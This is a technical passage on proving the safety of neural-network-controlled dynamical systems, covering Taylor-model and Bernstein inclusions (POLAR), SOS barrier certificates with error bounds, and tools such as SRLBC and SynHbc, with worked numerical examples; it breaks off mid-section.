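Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, start with one Taylor model for each input of a layer and process the layer in four steps:

1. Multiply the incoming Taylor models by the layer's weights and add the biases.
2. Compute an interval that contains each neuron's input, and approximate the activation function by a polynomial on that interval.
3. Bound the error of that polynomial on the interval.
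4. Compose the results of steps 1 to 3, which gives the Taylor models that enter the next layer.

For the network −2 tanh(x), the input is x with remainder 0. On the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, the line 0.6875x with remainder ±0.135 is a Taylor model of tanh. Multiplying it by the output weight −2 gives −1.375x ± 0.27, the inclusion found earlier with a grid. In a deeper network, each layer would also scale the remainder it receives, roughly in proportion to its weights and the slope of its polynomials.

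### Where plain Taylor expansion fails

A natural choice for step 2 is the Taylor polynomial of the activation function at the midpoint of the interval. Lagrange's formula then bounds the error using the next derivative, but this bound can be false for ReLU. On the interval from −1 to 3, the midpoint is 1, where ReLU has value 1 and slope 1, so its Taylor polynomial is x. ReLU's second derivative is 0 wherever it exists, so the formula would give an error bound of 0. But at −1 the polynomial equals −1 and ReLU equals 0. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore use linear bounds instead of Taylor expansion when a function is not twice continuously differentiable.

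Taylor expansions of smooth activation functions can be inaccurate on wide intervals. The Taylor series of tanh at 0 converges only for |x| below π/2, or about 1.57, so beyond that point raising the order eventually makes the approximation worse. Even within that range, the cubic x − x³/3 is a poor surrogate for the running example. After multiplication by −2, its error at x = 1.5 is 1.06, four times the largest error of the straight line.

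The draft of *POLAR* gives a more extreme case, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two sigmoid neurons each, and one sigmoid output. With plain Taylor arithmetic at order 2, the remainders reach the order of 10²³ in the first hidden layer. The draft attributes this to coarse Taylor approximations, but they cannot alone explain remainders that large. The third derivative of the sigmoid is at most 1/8 in absolute value, so its second-order Taylor error on an interval of half-width r is at most r³/48. In this network r is below 10, which limits the error to about 21, still too large to be useful for a neuron whose output lies between 0 and 1. The rest presumably comes from computing the derivative bound in interval arithmetic, which treats repeated occurrences of the same variable as independent.

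### Bernstein polynomials for single neurons

POLAR avoids both problems by approximating the activation function with a Bernstein polynomial. Like ReachNN, it bounds the error using samples and a Lipschitz constant. But an activation function has only one input, so the number of samples per neuron need not grow with the dimension of the state.

POLAR needs no samples for ReLU. On an interval that contains 0 in its interior, ReLU is convex and its Bernstein polynomial p lies on or above it. The gap is largest at 0, where it equals p(0). Shifting p down by half that gap gives p − p(0)/2 with remainder ±p(0)/2. On the interval from −1 to 1, degree 1 gives x/2 + 0.25 with remainder ±0.25, and degree 2 halves the remainder. Degree 3 gives the same polynomial as degree 2, and degree 4 reduces the remainder only to about ±0.094.

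In the sigmoid example, Bernstein polynomials reduce the final remainder from an astronomically large number to ±0.132, which gives a usable bound on the output. But with the coefficients printed in the draft's appendix, the polynomial differs from its constant term of 0.792 by less than 0.016, so the result is little better than a plain output range.

The draft of POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for every neuron and failed on one benchmark that two other tools could prove. The final version computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder after composition. A steeper polynomial enlarges the incoming remainder more, so the more accurate polynomial can give the larger composed remainder. Huang and colleagues show this with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, with slopes of 0.25 and 0.24855 at the origin, and an incoming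 remainder of ±0.1. The first cubic is more accurate on its own, but they report a composed remainder of about ±0.047 for it and about ±0.025 for the second. The arithmetic rules above give about ±0.026 for the first, which is still larger than ±0.025 but by much less than they report.

### Symbolic remainders

Replacing remainders by intervals after every layer also loses the cancellation between errors, a loss known as the wrapping effect. Suppose two errors e₁ and e₂ each lie in ±0.1, one layer computes e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, and the next adds the two results. Interval arithmetic gives ±0.2 for each result and ±0.4 for their sum, but the sum is 2e₁, which lies in ±0.2.

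Symbolic remainders reduce it by postponing the interval evaluation until the end. The algorithm stores the original error intervals together with the combined matrix that the layers have applied to them so far, and it multiplies that matrix by each new layer's matrix. In the small example the combined matrix is (2, 0), so e₂ drops out. Postponing the evaluation works only for the linear part of each layer's polynomial. The quadratic and higher terms still need an interval at every layer.

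Symbolic remainders reduce the sigmoid network's final remainder from ±0.132 to ±0.069, but they make the running time grow with the square of the number of layers instead of linearly, because each new layer has to update the matrices for all earlier errors.

### POLAR's results

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on ReachNN's 24 controllers and on four harder systems with six to twelve state variables. They report that it succeeded in all 28 cases and was on average 8 times faster, and up to 71 times faster, than the next fastest tool. These successes may include cases where POLAR showed that a property fails. In the later comparison by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express, an improved version of POLAR, disproved the property for four of the same 24 controllers.

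The hardest test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The table shows the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control steps with polynomials of order 4.

| Half-width of the starting box | Plain Taylor models | With symbolic remainders | With symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials | Time for the last method (seconds) |
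|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 304 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 | 396 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | 0.037 | 1,271 |

Plain Taylor models work for the smaller boxes. Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. Bernstein polynomials matter only for the largest box, where POLAR chose them for about 3% of the neurons. Making the starting box eight times as wide made the remainder about 600 times as wide.

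POLAR-Express added the shifted Bernstein polynomial for ReLU and processed the neurons of each layer in parallel. It finished the quadrotor test in 529 seconds, while the six other tools that Wang and colleagues tried all failed. They also tested a baseline that used a strong network verifier only to compute output ranges and Flow* to track the plant's state. It returned "unknown" for 22 of ReachNN's 24 controllers, so tight output ranges did not make up for losing how the controller's output depends on the state.

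By 2026, the leading tools had largely moved to simpler enclosures for the network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools in that year's competition for neural-controlled systems. POLAR was not among them. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but encloses the network's outputs in zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope. CORA uses a polynomial version of zonotopes, and immrax uses linear bounds.

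Linear upper and lower bounds with the same slope form a Taylor model of order 1. Linear bounds also suit graphics processors, which work best on arrays of fixed size. The number of terms in a general polynomial grows quickly with its order and the number of variables, so *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) restricts its Taylor models to linear and nearly quadratic polynomials. *TERA* (2026), a Taylor model tool for plants, leaves neural controllers to future work.

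### Small boxes and the whole domain

Like ReachNN, all of these tools enclose the network only on states that trajectories can reach in a limited time. One benchmark in the 2026 competition is a cart with a rotating weight and four state variables. The starting box has side 0.1, and the task is to prove that the state stays between −2 and 2 in every coordinate for 20 seconds. Covering that whole region would take 40⁴ (2.56 million) boxes of the starting size.

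A barrier proof instead needs an inclusion wherever B could be 0. If B is already known, a thin layer of boxes around its zero set is enough. For linear plants, *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) similarly shows that trajectories cannot leave a set by checking the velocity only on the set's boundary. During the search for B, however, the zero set could lie anywhere outside the unsafe states, so the boxes have to cover all of that region.

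POLAR's polynomials also express the control input at each step as a function of the initial state, but the Lie derivative in a barrier proof requires it as a function of the current state. Starting the layer-by-layer calculation with the current state x and remainder 0 on the chosen box, as in the tanh example, fixes this.

### One SOS condition per box

Taylor models can serve a barrier proof if the domain is a union of small boxes, each with its own polynomial pᵢ and remainder ±μᵢ. Let hᵢ ≥ 0 describe box i (with several inequalities, each gets its own multiplier), and let LBᵢ be the Lie derivative with control input pᵢ(x) + e. Condition 3 of the barrier theorem then becomes one requirement per box:

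LBᵢ − λᵢB − φᵢhᵢ − ψᵢ(μᵢ² − e²) − ε₁ is SOS in x and e,

where λᵢ is any polynomial and φᵢ and ψᵢ are SOS multipliers. B is the same in every box. The polynomials pᵢ don't have to join up at the edges, because the trajectory follows the real network and the condition concerns only its velocity at each state.

For the running example with B = 1 − x², two boxes are enough, one around each zero of B. Take the box from 0.9 to 1.1. The tangent to −2 tanh(x) at x = 1 is approximately p = −0.84x − 0.683, and Lagrange's formula gives a remainder of at most ±0.007, nearly forty times smaller than the μ = 0.27 of the single line over the whole domain. The Lie derivative is

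LB = −2x(x + p + e) = −0.32x² + 1.366x − 2xe.

The polynomial h = (x − 0.9)(1.1 − x) describes the box. With λ = 0, φ = 1 and ψ = 100, the expression before subtracting ε₁ is

(10e − 0.1x)² + 0.67x² − 0.634x + 0.9851.

The quadratic in x never falls below 0.83, so the whole expression is SOS with ample margin for ε₁. By symmetry, the same argument applies to the box around −1. If B were unknown, twelve boxes of width 0.2 would cover every state from −1.2 to 1.2, with a remainder within ±0.008 in each.

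Smaller boxes allow low-degree polynomials. Halving every side of a box cuts the remainder of a linear Taylor polynomial to about a quarter, but in n dimensions it also multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) uses this kind of remainder on each box to enclose a system's equations of motion, though not for an SOS proof.

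No published SOS barrier proof seems to use a separate Taylor model of a neural controller on each box. The tools for one exist, since the verifier that Li and colleagues describe can return linear bounds for a network on any box.

The closest work is *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022), which imposes one SOS condition per region, using linear bounds on the network. Their network predicts the next state of the whole closed loop, in discrete time and with random noise, and they obtain a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. They introduce a variable y for the network's output and use a multiplier to keep it between the two linear bounds, which may have different slopes.

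They used barriers of degree 4, with these results for linear bounds:

| System | State variables | Network | Regions | Proven probability of safety | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 layer of 64 | 120 | 0.995 | 0.09 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 layers of 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6.3 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 layer of 128 | 960 | 0.375 | 18 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 layer of 128 | 3,840 | 0.599 | 225 |
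| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 layer of 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 171 |

These guarantees appear to cover only one time step. Mazouz and colleagues compute the probability as 1 − (η + βN), where N is the number of time steps, η bounds the barrier's value on the starting states and β bounds its expected increase per step. Their printed probabilities match their values of β only for N = 1. For the cart and pole with 3,840 regions, β is 0.385, so the same certificate gives no guarantee for three or more steps.

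With one condition per box, the running time can grow faster than the number of boxes. For the cart and pole, four times as many regions took more than twelve times as long, because all the conditions share the unknown B and the solver has to handle them together. A neural controller with a known polynomial plant would need smaller conditions. Mazouz and colleagues need an extra variable for each of the four state variables, which gives eight variables and Gram matrices with 45 rows at degree 4. A controller with one input would need only one extra variable, e, and the Gram matrix for a Lie derivative of degree 4 would have 21 rows.

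If B is fixed, each box becomes a separate problem, so a program can solve the boxes in parallel and skip those where B has no zero. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) similarly discards regions that cannot affect the result, although its barrier is a neural network and its proof doesn't use SOS.

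## Searching for a barrier that holds for every error within the bound

With p(x) + e in place of the network, the closed loop is x′ = f(x, p(x) + e), and the Lie derivative of a candidate barrier depends on the error e as well as the state:

LB(x, e) = Σ ∂B/∂xᵢ · fᵢ(x, p(x) + e), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Condition 3 of the barrier theorem must now hold for every e between −μ and μ. Conditions 1 and 2 stay the same because they do not involve the controller.

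B must depend on x alone. The proof of the barrier theorem requires B to change continuously along a trajectory, but the model error e may jump from one moment to the next. A function of both x and e could therefore jump from positive to negative without passing through 0.

### The SOS program

As before, the polynomials g, q and h describe the starting set, the unsafe set and the domain. The search looks for a polynomial B and multipliers such that

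1. B − σg is SOS,
2. −B − κq − ε₂ is SOS, and
3. LB − λB − φh − ψ(μ² − e²) − ε₁ is SOS in x and e.

The multipliers σ, κ, φ and ψ are SOS, λ is any polynomial, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive numbers. Only the third line differs from the program for a polynomial controller. Its new term, ψ(μ² − e²), is non-negative for errors within the bound, and LB may be negative for larger errors. Similarly, φh lets LB be negative outside the domain, where the error bound is unproven.

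When B = 0 at a state in the domain and the error is within the bound, LB is therefore the sum of an SOS polynomial, two non-negative terms and ε₁, so it is positive.

In Yang and colleagues' version of this program, λ and φ depend only on x, while ψ depends on both x and e. Letting λ and φ also depend on e would still be sound but would add unknowns.

The extra variable e adds relatively little computation in high dimensions. If the third line has degree 4, its Gram matrix grows from 6 rows to 10 for a system with two state variables, but only from 91 to 105 for one with twelve. When the control input enters the plant linearly, as in the running example, LB is linear in e. Its smallest value then occurs at e = μ or e = −μ, so two conditions in x alone can replace the third line. With m control inputs, this requires 2ᵐ conditions, one for each combination of extreme errors, so keeping the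 extra variables takes less computation when there are many inputs.

### A certificate to check by hand

In the running example, the surrogate p = −1.375x with μ = 0.27 gives the closed loop x′ = −0.375x + e. For B = 1 − x² the Lie derivative is

LB = −2x(−0.375x + e) = 0.75x² − 2xe.

Take λ = −0.4, φ = 0 and ψ = 4. Before subtracting ε₁, the third expression is

LB + 0.4B − 4(μ² − e²)
= 0.75x² − 2xe + 0.4 − 0.4x² − 0.2916 + 4e²
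= (2e − x/2)² + 0.1x² + 0.1084.

Expanding the square in the last step gives 4e² − 2xe + 0.25x². Adding 0.1x² gives the required 0.35x² term, and the constant is 0.4 − 0.2916 = 0.1084. The expression is therefore a sum of squares and a positive constant, so it is SOS, and any ε₁ up to 0.1084 works. The first two conditions already hold with σ = κ = 1, so the certificate is complete.

Where B = 0, the term 0.4B disappears and the identity becomes

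LB = (2e − x/2)² + 0.1x² + 0.1084 + 4(0.27² − e²).

For errors between −0.27 and 0.27, the last term is non-negative. At x = ±1, B equals 0 and 0.1x² contributes 0.1, so LB is at least 0.2084. Direct calculation at x = 1 gives LB = 0.75 − 2e, which is at least 0.21, nearly the same bound. The real neuron's error there is about −0.148, which pushes the state inwards, so its Lie derivative is about 1.05.

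The proof doesn't contain tanh anywhere. It covers every continuous controller that stays within 0.27 of −1.375x on the domain.

### Products of unknowns

In the hand check, someone had already supplied B and the multipliers. A solver has to find all of them. Suppose it looks for a barrier of the form B = b₀ − b₂x² in the running example, with constants λ and ψ and with φ = 0. For the vector (1, x, e), the Gram matrix of the third expression has the rows

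- (−λb₀ − 0.0729ψ − ε₁, 0, 0)
- (0, (0.75 + λ)b₂, −b₂)
- (0, −b₂, ψ)

A requirement that a matrix be positive semidefinite is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) if the matrix's entries are linear in the unknowns. Here the entries contain the products λb₀ and λb₂, so the requirement is a bilinear matrix inequality (BMI). Semidefinite solvers rely on the average of two solutions being another solution, which is guaranteed for an LMI but not for a BMI. Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard in *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*.

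The other terms are linear in the unknown coefficients, LB because f and p are known and ψ(μ² − e²) because μ is known. A second product of unknowns appears only if the solver also searches for a larger starting set. If that set has the form s(x) ≤ ρ with unknown ρ, the first condition becomes "B − σ(ρ − s) is SOS", which contains the product σρ.

Yang and colleagues pass the whole bilinear problem to PENBMI, a solver that combines penalty and barrier methods from numerical optimisation. Such a solver works towards a nearby solution and may miss a better one elsewhere.

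Another option is to alternate between holding B fixed while finding the multipliers and holding λ and σ fixed while finding a new B and a larger ρ. Each step is an ordinary semidefinite program. The previous solution remains feasible, so ρ never shrinks in exact arithmetic, but the process needs a valid B to start from and can stall below the best value. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of alternation in a harder setting, where the controller is also unknown.

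The bilinear term λB also becomes linear if the user chooses λ in advance. Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, set λ to a fixed number and require, in the present sign convention, LB ≥ λB at every state of the domain. The choice of number matters even in the running example with B = 1 − x²:

- λ = 0 fails because LB is 0 at the origin when e = 0, which leaves no room for ε₁.
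- λ = −1 fails because at x = 1.5 and e = 0.27, LB is about 0.88 but λB is 1.25.
- Any constant between about −0.63 and −0.12 works, even with φ = 0.

A user who tried only 0 and −1 would reject a valid barrier. Chaubey and colleagues likewise note that a polynomial λ of unrestricted sign gives the search more freedom than a fixed rate.

In *An efficient framework for barrier certificate generation of uncertain nonlinear hybrid systems*, Yang, Wu and Lin (2020) instead start by using SOS to find a barrier for a system without uncertainty. They then treat that barrier as a candidate for the uncertain system and apply interval analysis. For a neural controller, this would correspond to searching with e = 0 and checking the other errors afterwards.

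### The SRLBC loop

If no barrier exists for the given controller, no solver will find one. Yang and colleagues therefore let the search influence the controller. Their tool SRLBC, published in 2021, alternates between training and verification:

1. Train the network by reinforcement learning.
2. Compute a polynomial inclusion for it.
3. Find the largest starting region from which a barrier can prove safety.
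4. If this region contains the required starting set, stop. Otherwise adjust the barrier, add it to the training reward and return to step 1.

Training uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method for continuous control inputs. An actor network outputs the control input, and a critic network estimates the future reward of applying it. Simulated runs start from a regular grid of states in the starting set. In the first round, the reward at each step is the distance from the current state to the unsafe set.

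Step 3 keeps the shape of the required starting set and varies its size. For a disc, the solver maximises the squared radius ρ subject to the three SOS conditions. In the running example, the starting set is x² ≤ ρ, and the required ρ is 0.25. The barriers B = r² − x² work for every r from 1 to just below 1.2, so safety is provable for every ρ below 1.44, and these starting sets together cover every state outside the unsafe set.

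If the largest region is too small, SRLBC changes the coefficients of B as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, to make it non-negative on the required starting set and negative on the unsafe set. This step ignores the Lie derivative. SRLBC turns the two requirements into a quadratic program by enforcing them at mesh points, with a margin for the states in between. The margin comes from the gradient of the old barrier, so it doesn't strictly bound how much the new barrier changes between mesh points. This cannot cause a false claim of safety, because the adjusted function only guides training and is never used as the proof.

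The next round of training uses that function in its reward. If a simulated state has |B| < 0.1 and LB ≤ 0, the reward falls by |LB|, up to a cap. The actor thus learns to push the state back towards the positive side when it is near the barrier. Training covers only sampled states, so the verifier still has to compute a new polynomial inclusion and search for a new barrier.

Yang and colleagues note that the loop might never end, and suggest raising the degrees of the multipliers when it fails.

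### Two rounds on the Van der Pol system

SRLBC's main worked example is the controlled version of Prajna's two-dimensional system,

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ + u,

which Yang and colleagues call the Van der Pol system. The starting states form a disc around (1.5, 0) with radius 1.1, so the squared radius must reach 1.21. The unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (−1, −1).

The first network, with its cubic surrogate and an error bound of 0.05, gave a largest squared radius of 0.8132. That is about 67% of the required area. The barrier was

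B₀ = 11.716 + 22.8064x₁ + 21.5368x₂ − 4.5273x₁² + 13.8084x₁x₂ + 3.0453x₂².

With these printed coefficients, the disc is slightly too large. At (1.59, −0.897), just inside its edge, B₀ is about −0.03, and condition 1 holds only up to a squared radius of about 0.811. Rounding to four decimals cannot explain a difference this large, so it probably comes from the solver's numerical tolerance. The difference did not matter here because the region was too small anyway.

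SRLBC then adjusted the barrier to separate the full starting disc from the unsafe disc. The largest change was to the coefficient of x₁², which went from −4.5273 to −0.8954. After retraining with this barrier in the reward, the second network had two hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons, and the search found

B₁ = 10.3661 + 22.6569x₁ + 17.7852x₂ − 0.9037x₁² + 14.1832x₁x₂ + 0.9471x₂²

with a squared radius of 1.2201, less than 1% above the requirement. No coefficient of B₁ differs by more than 0.46 from the adjusted barrier that guided the training, so the network had largely adapted to that barrier.

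The printed B₁ passes a direct check of the first two conditions. It is at least 0.18 on the required starting disc and at most about −0.017 on the unsafe disc. The third condition can't be checked because the paper doesn't print the second network's surrogate or its error bound.

A tighter error bound might have proved the first network safe from every starting point in the disc, without retraining. When the first network's cubic replaces the controller, the Lie derivative of B₁ is positive wherever B₁ = 0 in the domain, as long as the error stays below about 0.02.

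### The SRLBC benchmarks

Yang and colleagues ran SRLBC on 12 systems with two to nine state variables. The networks had four hidden layers of 20 neurons for the two-dimensional systems and five layers of 30 for the others. SRLBC found a controller and a barrier for all 12, in at most three rounds each.

nncontroller, the tool used for comparison, trains a neural controller and a neural barrier together by supervised learning, then checks the barrier with an SMT solver. It solved 8 of the 12 problems. On the other four, it found nothing within 10,000 seconds in tests with one to five hidden layers and 10 to 40 neurons.

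| State variables | Number of systems | SRLBC (seconds) | nncontroller (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 36 to 55 | 7 to 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 56 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 46 and 41 | 79 and 185 |
| 5 | 1 | 423 | 2,217 |
| 6 | 2 | 383 and 943 | no result |
| 7 | 1 | 1,829 | no result |
| 9 | 1 | 6,209 | no result |

On the eight systems that both tools solved, SRLBC took 92 seconds on average and nncontroller about 320. Almost all of this difference comes from the five-dimensional system. Without it, the averages are 44 and 48 seconds, and nncontroller was faster on all five systems with two or three variables. SRLBC's clearer advantage is that it still worked with six or more variables. Yang and colleagues attribute this advantage to nncontroller's training set, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

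SRLBC also solved a 12-dimensional system, in 54,314 seconds, or about 15 hours. Nncontroller failed on it.

The times cover the whole loop, so they don't show whether training, approximation or the barrier search took the most time. More importantly, the paper gives no error bound for any of the 12 systems or for the 12-dimensional one. The solver found barriers for the polynomial models, but a reader cannot tell how much controller error those barriers allow for, or how the networks were proved to stay within it.

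### Learned candidates and three matrix inequalities

Later work by many of the same researchers avoids the bilinear problem by guessing B first. If B is fixed, λB is linear in λ, and the three conditions no longer share any unknowns. Each becomes a separate LMI test. In the running example with b₀ = b₂ = 1, the third test amounts to finding λ and ψ with

(0.75 + λ)ψ ≥ 1 and −λ ≥ 0.0729ψ + ε₁.

The values λ = −0.4 and ψ = 4 satisfy both, since 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 and 0.4 exceeds 0.2916.

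The guess comes from a neural network whose layers only add and multiply, so its output is a polynomial in the state. Zhao, Qi and colleagues, in *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems*, developed this approach for systems without a neural controller. The paper on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete jumps, extends the approach in a tool named SynHbc and explains the loop in detail.

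SynHbc samples states from the relevant sets and trains the network to reduce violations of the barrier conditions. Random samples almost never land on B = 0, so the training uses the stronger requirement LB − λB > 0 throughout the domain, with a polynomial λ learned alongside B. The LMI tests then keep B fixed and search for a new λ.

If a test fails, SynHbc looks for states that violate the condition, known as counterexamples. It

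1. finds the worst violation by polynomial optimisation,
2. finds the nearest point where B = 0,
3. samples around the midpoint of the two and keeps the samples that really violate the condition, and
4. fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around them and draws new training points from it.

With an uncertain controller, a counterexample to the third condition consists of a state and an error. In the running example, the candidate B = 0.25 − x² fails at x = 0.5 and e = 0.27, where LB is about −0.08.

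SynHbc finished faster when many counterexamples were fed back at once. On a system with eight state variables, it needed 7 rounds and 54 seconds with 100 counterexamples per round, compared with 13 rounds and 112 seconds with one per round.

Zhao and colleagues compared SynHbc with both older ways of handling the bilinear term on 36 systems, with a limit of one hour each. SynHbc solved 34 of them, PENBMI solved 16, and semidefinite programs with multipliers chosen in advance solved 17. PENBMI ran out of time on some systems with nine or more variables, while SynHbc solved one with 23 variables in 1,995 seconds, almost all of it spent on the LMI tests. But PENBMI solved the two systems that SynHbc did not, in 2 and 5 seconds.

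None of these systems had a neural controller, so the tests contained no approximation error. In *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to neural controllers. They learn a candidate barrier and verify it with three LMI feasibility tests instead of an SMT solver, and they report better efficiency and scaling on benchmarks. If a polynomial inclusion represents the controller, the test for condition 3 is the third line of the SOS program above with B fixed.

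### NBCRL and work from 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines learned barriers with SRLBC's retraining loop. Its tool, NBCRL, trains a controller by deep reinforcement learning, approximates it by a polynomial inclusion, and uses SOS to verify a learned barrier. If verification fails, NBCRL adds the failed barrier to the reward as a penalty for the next round of training. SRLBC instead first computed the largest provable starting region and then adjusted the barrier by quadratic programming. NBCRL's largest system had 12 dimensions, the same as SRLBC's four years earlier.

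The *NBCRL* code repository by mxrush129 includes an example script for one benchmark that trains the controller for up to ten rounds and searches for a barrier after each. The script substitutes the controller into the plant as a single expression, and its settings contain no error bound μ. If the error does not enter the third SOS condition, the result applies only to the polynomial, so anyone using the code for a safety proof needs to check this.

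Replacing semidefinite programming with linear programming can reduce the computation needed for the check. *Incremental Synthesis of Safe Controller Guided by Learning-Enabled Barrier Certificates* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, presented at the formal methods conference FM in May 2026) describes a method of this kind. A linear program can prove that a polynomial is positive on a set by, for instance, writing it as a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of products of the set's defining polynomials. Linear programs are easier to solve than semidefinite programs of similar size, but the proof may need polynomials of higher degree.

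A vector of barriers can prove safety in some cases where a single barrier of the same form cannot. *Learning aided safe controller synthesis with formal guarantees* uses reinforcement learning to produce the controller and deep learning to help find such a vector.

Non-polynomial terms in the plant sometimes need no error variable. Chaubey and colleagues replace sin θ and cos θ with new state variables s and c, which have polynomial equations of motion and satisfy s² + c² = 1. They compared this exact substitution with polynomial approximations on separate regions, each with a proven error bound. With the approximations, the barrier condition had to hold in every region and for every admissible error. On models of a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor, the exact version certified a larger part of the safe set and took less computation than the finest approximation they tried. A tanh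 neuron is harder to treat this way because no polynomial equation links x and tanh(x).

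## How the error bound makes safety harder to prove

A barrier proof for a polynomial inclusion must cover every controller in the inclusion, even those worse than the real network. When the control input enters the plant linearly, a single inequality shows exactly how much stricter this makes the barrier condition at each state.

### The cost at the barrier

Write the plant as x′ = f₀(x) + g(x)u, where f₀ is the motion without control and g is the direction in which the control pushes the state. (From here on, g no longer stands for the polynomial that describes the starting set.) With u = p(x) + e, the Lie derivative is

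LB(x, e) = L₀B(x) + e · (∇B(x)·g(x)),

where L₀B = ∇B·(f₀ + gp) is its value when e = 0. The second term is smallest when e has size μ and the opposite sign to ∇B·g. Condition 3 of the barrier theorem therefore holds for every error within the bound exactly when

L₀B(x) > μ · |∇B(x)·g(x)|

at every state of the domain where B(x) = 0. A plant with several inputs has one such cost term for each input, and the terms add up.

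Dividing L₀B by |∇B·g| gives the largest error the barrier can tolerate at a given state. The smallest of these ratios along B = 0 is the barrier's tolerance γ, and the proof needs μ < γ. Multiplying B by 10 scales L₀B and |∇B·g| equally, so it does not change the tolerance.

Controller errors make safety hardest to prove where B is steep in the direction that the control pushes. The effect of an error also depends on the plant. In ReachNN's test system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁, the control direction is (0, x₂²), so a controller error has no effect on x₂′ at x₂ = 0, and its effect at x₂ = 2 is four times its effect at x₂ = 1.

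Where ∇B·g = 0, neither the controller nor the approximation error affects the Lie derivative of B. Suppose x₁ is a car's distance from a wall, x₂ is the rate at which that distance changes, and x₂′ = u. The barrier B = x₁ − 1 depends only on distance, so its Lie derivative is x₂ whatever the controller does. This is negative whenever the car approaches the wall, so the proof fails. A usable barrier has to require more distance at higher speed. Its Lie derivative then depends on the controller, so controller errors make safety harder to prove.

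In the running example, f₀ = x and g = 1. With B = 1 − x² and p = −1.375x, L₀B is 0.75 and |∇B·g| is 2 at x = 1. The tolerance is therefore 0.75/2 = 0.375, and the proof works with μ = 0.27 because it is smaller.

The error bound also limits where a barrier can lie. For B = r² − x², the worst velocity at x = r is −0.375r + 0.27, which is negative only if r > 0.72. Under the real network, the state never grows beyond its starting value, which is at most 0.5. But the inclusion also contains the controller u = −1.375x + 0.27, which drives the state towards 0.72. If the unsafe set began at 0.7, no barrier could prove safety from this inclusion, although the real system would be safe.

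Control theorists study this kind of enlargement as input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) adds a margin to the barrier that grows with the disturbance, so the guarantee covers a larger set than the original. In the example, an error of up to 0.27 enlarges the set |x| ≤ 0.5 to |x| ≤ 0.72.

### Where the margin goes

At x = 1, the real network moves the state inwards at a speed of 0.523, but the proof can rely on only 0.105. Adding the proof's assumptions one at a time shows how much of the difference each one accounts for.

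| What the proof uses | Worst velocity at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| The real network | −0.523 |
| The surrogate −1.375x, with no error | −0.375 |
| The surrogate and the size of its error at x = 1, but not the sign | −0.227 |
| The surrogate and its largest error on the domain, 0.252 | −0.123 |
| The surrogate and the proven bound, 0.27 | −0.105 |

The surrogate is weaker than the network at x = 1, which accounts for 0.148 of the loss. The real error pushes the state inwards, but a bound on only its size also allows an outward push, which adds another 0.148. Using one bound for all states adds 0.104, because the largest errors occur near ±0.63 and at ±1.5, not on the barrier. The remaining 0.018 comes from the safety margin in the grid proof of μ.

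The proof has to allow for the worst possible error within the bound μ at every point of the barrier. A real network's error is a fixed function of the state, and it may push the state outwards at some points and inwards at others. The bound μ contains no information about the error's direction at each point.

### Domain and degree

The surrogate has to fit the network on the whole domain, so a larger domain usually makes it less accurate at the barrier. The next table gives the worst velocity at x = 1 for several domains and surrogates.

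| Domain | Surrogate | μ | Worst velocity at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.525x | 0.17 | −0.355 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.375x | 0.27 | −0.105 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.916x + 0.335x³ | 0.07 | −0.511 |
| −3 to 3 | −0.88x | 0.65 | +0.77 |
| −3 to 3 | −1.454x + 0.096x³ | 0.23 | −0.128 |

On the largest domain, the proof with the line fails even with zero error, because the surrogate's closed loop is x′ = 0.12x, which moves the state away from the origin. A steeper line would not help. Its slope must be below −1 to push the state inwards, but such a line differs from the network by more than 1 at x = 3. The resulting error bound is larger than the inward push everywhere between the starting and unsafe sets.

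The proof works on the largest domain with a cubic, and the margin is about the same as with a line on half that domain. When the problem allows it, shrinking the domain takes less computation than raising the degree. Here the domain can stop at ±1.2, where the unsafe states begin, because a trajectory from the starting set cannot leave this domain without first crossing the barrier. Shrinking the domain from ±1.5 to ±1.2 more than triples the margin without raising the degree.

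### Multipliers of limited degree

Even when the inequality at the barrier holds, the SOS search may fail because its multipliers have too low a degree. The cubic on the domain from −3 to 3 is an example. Its Lie derivative is

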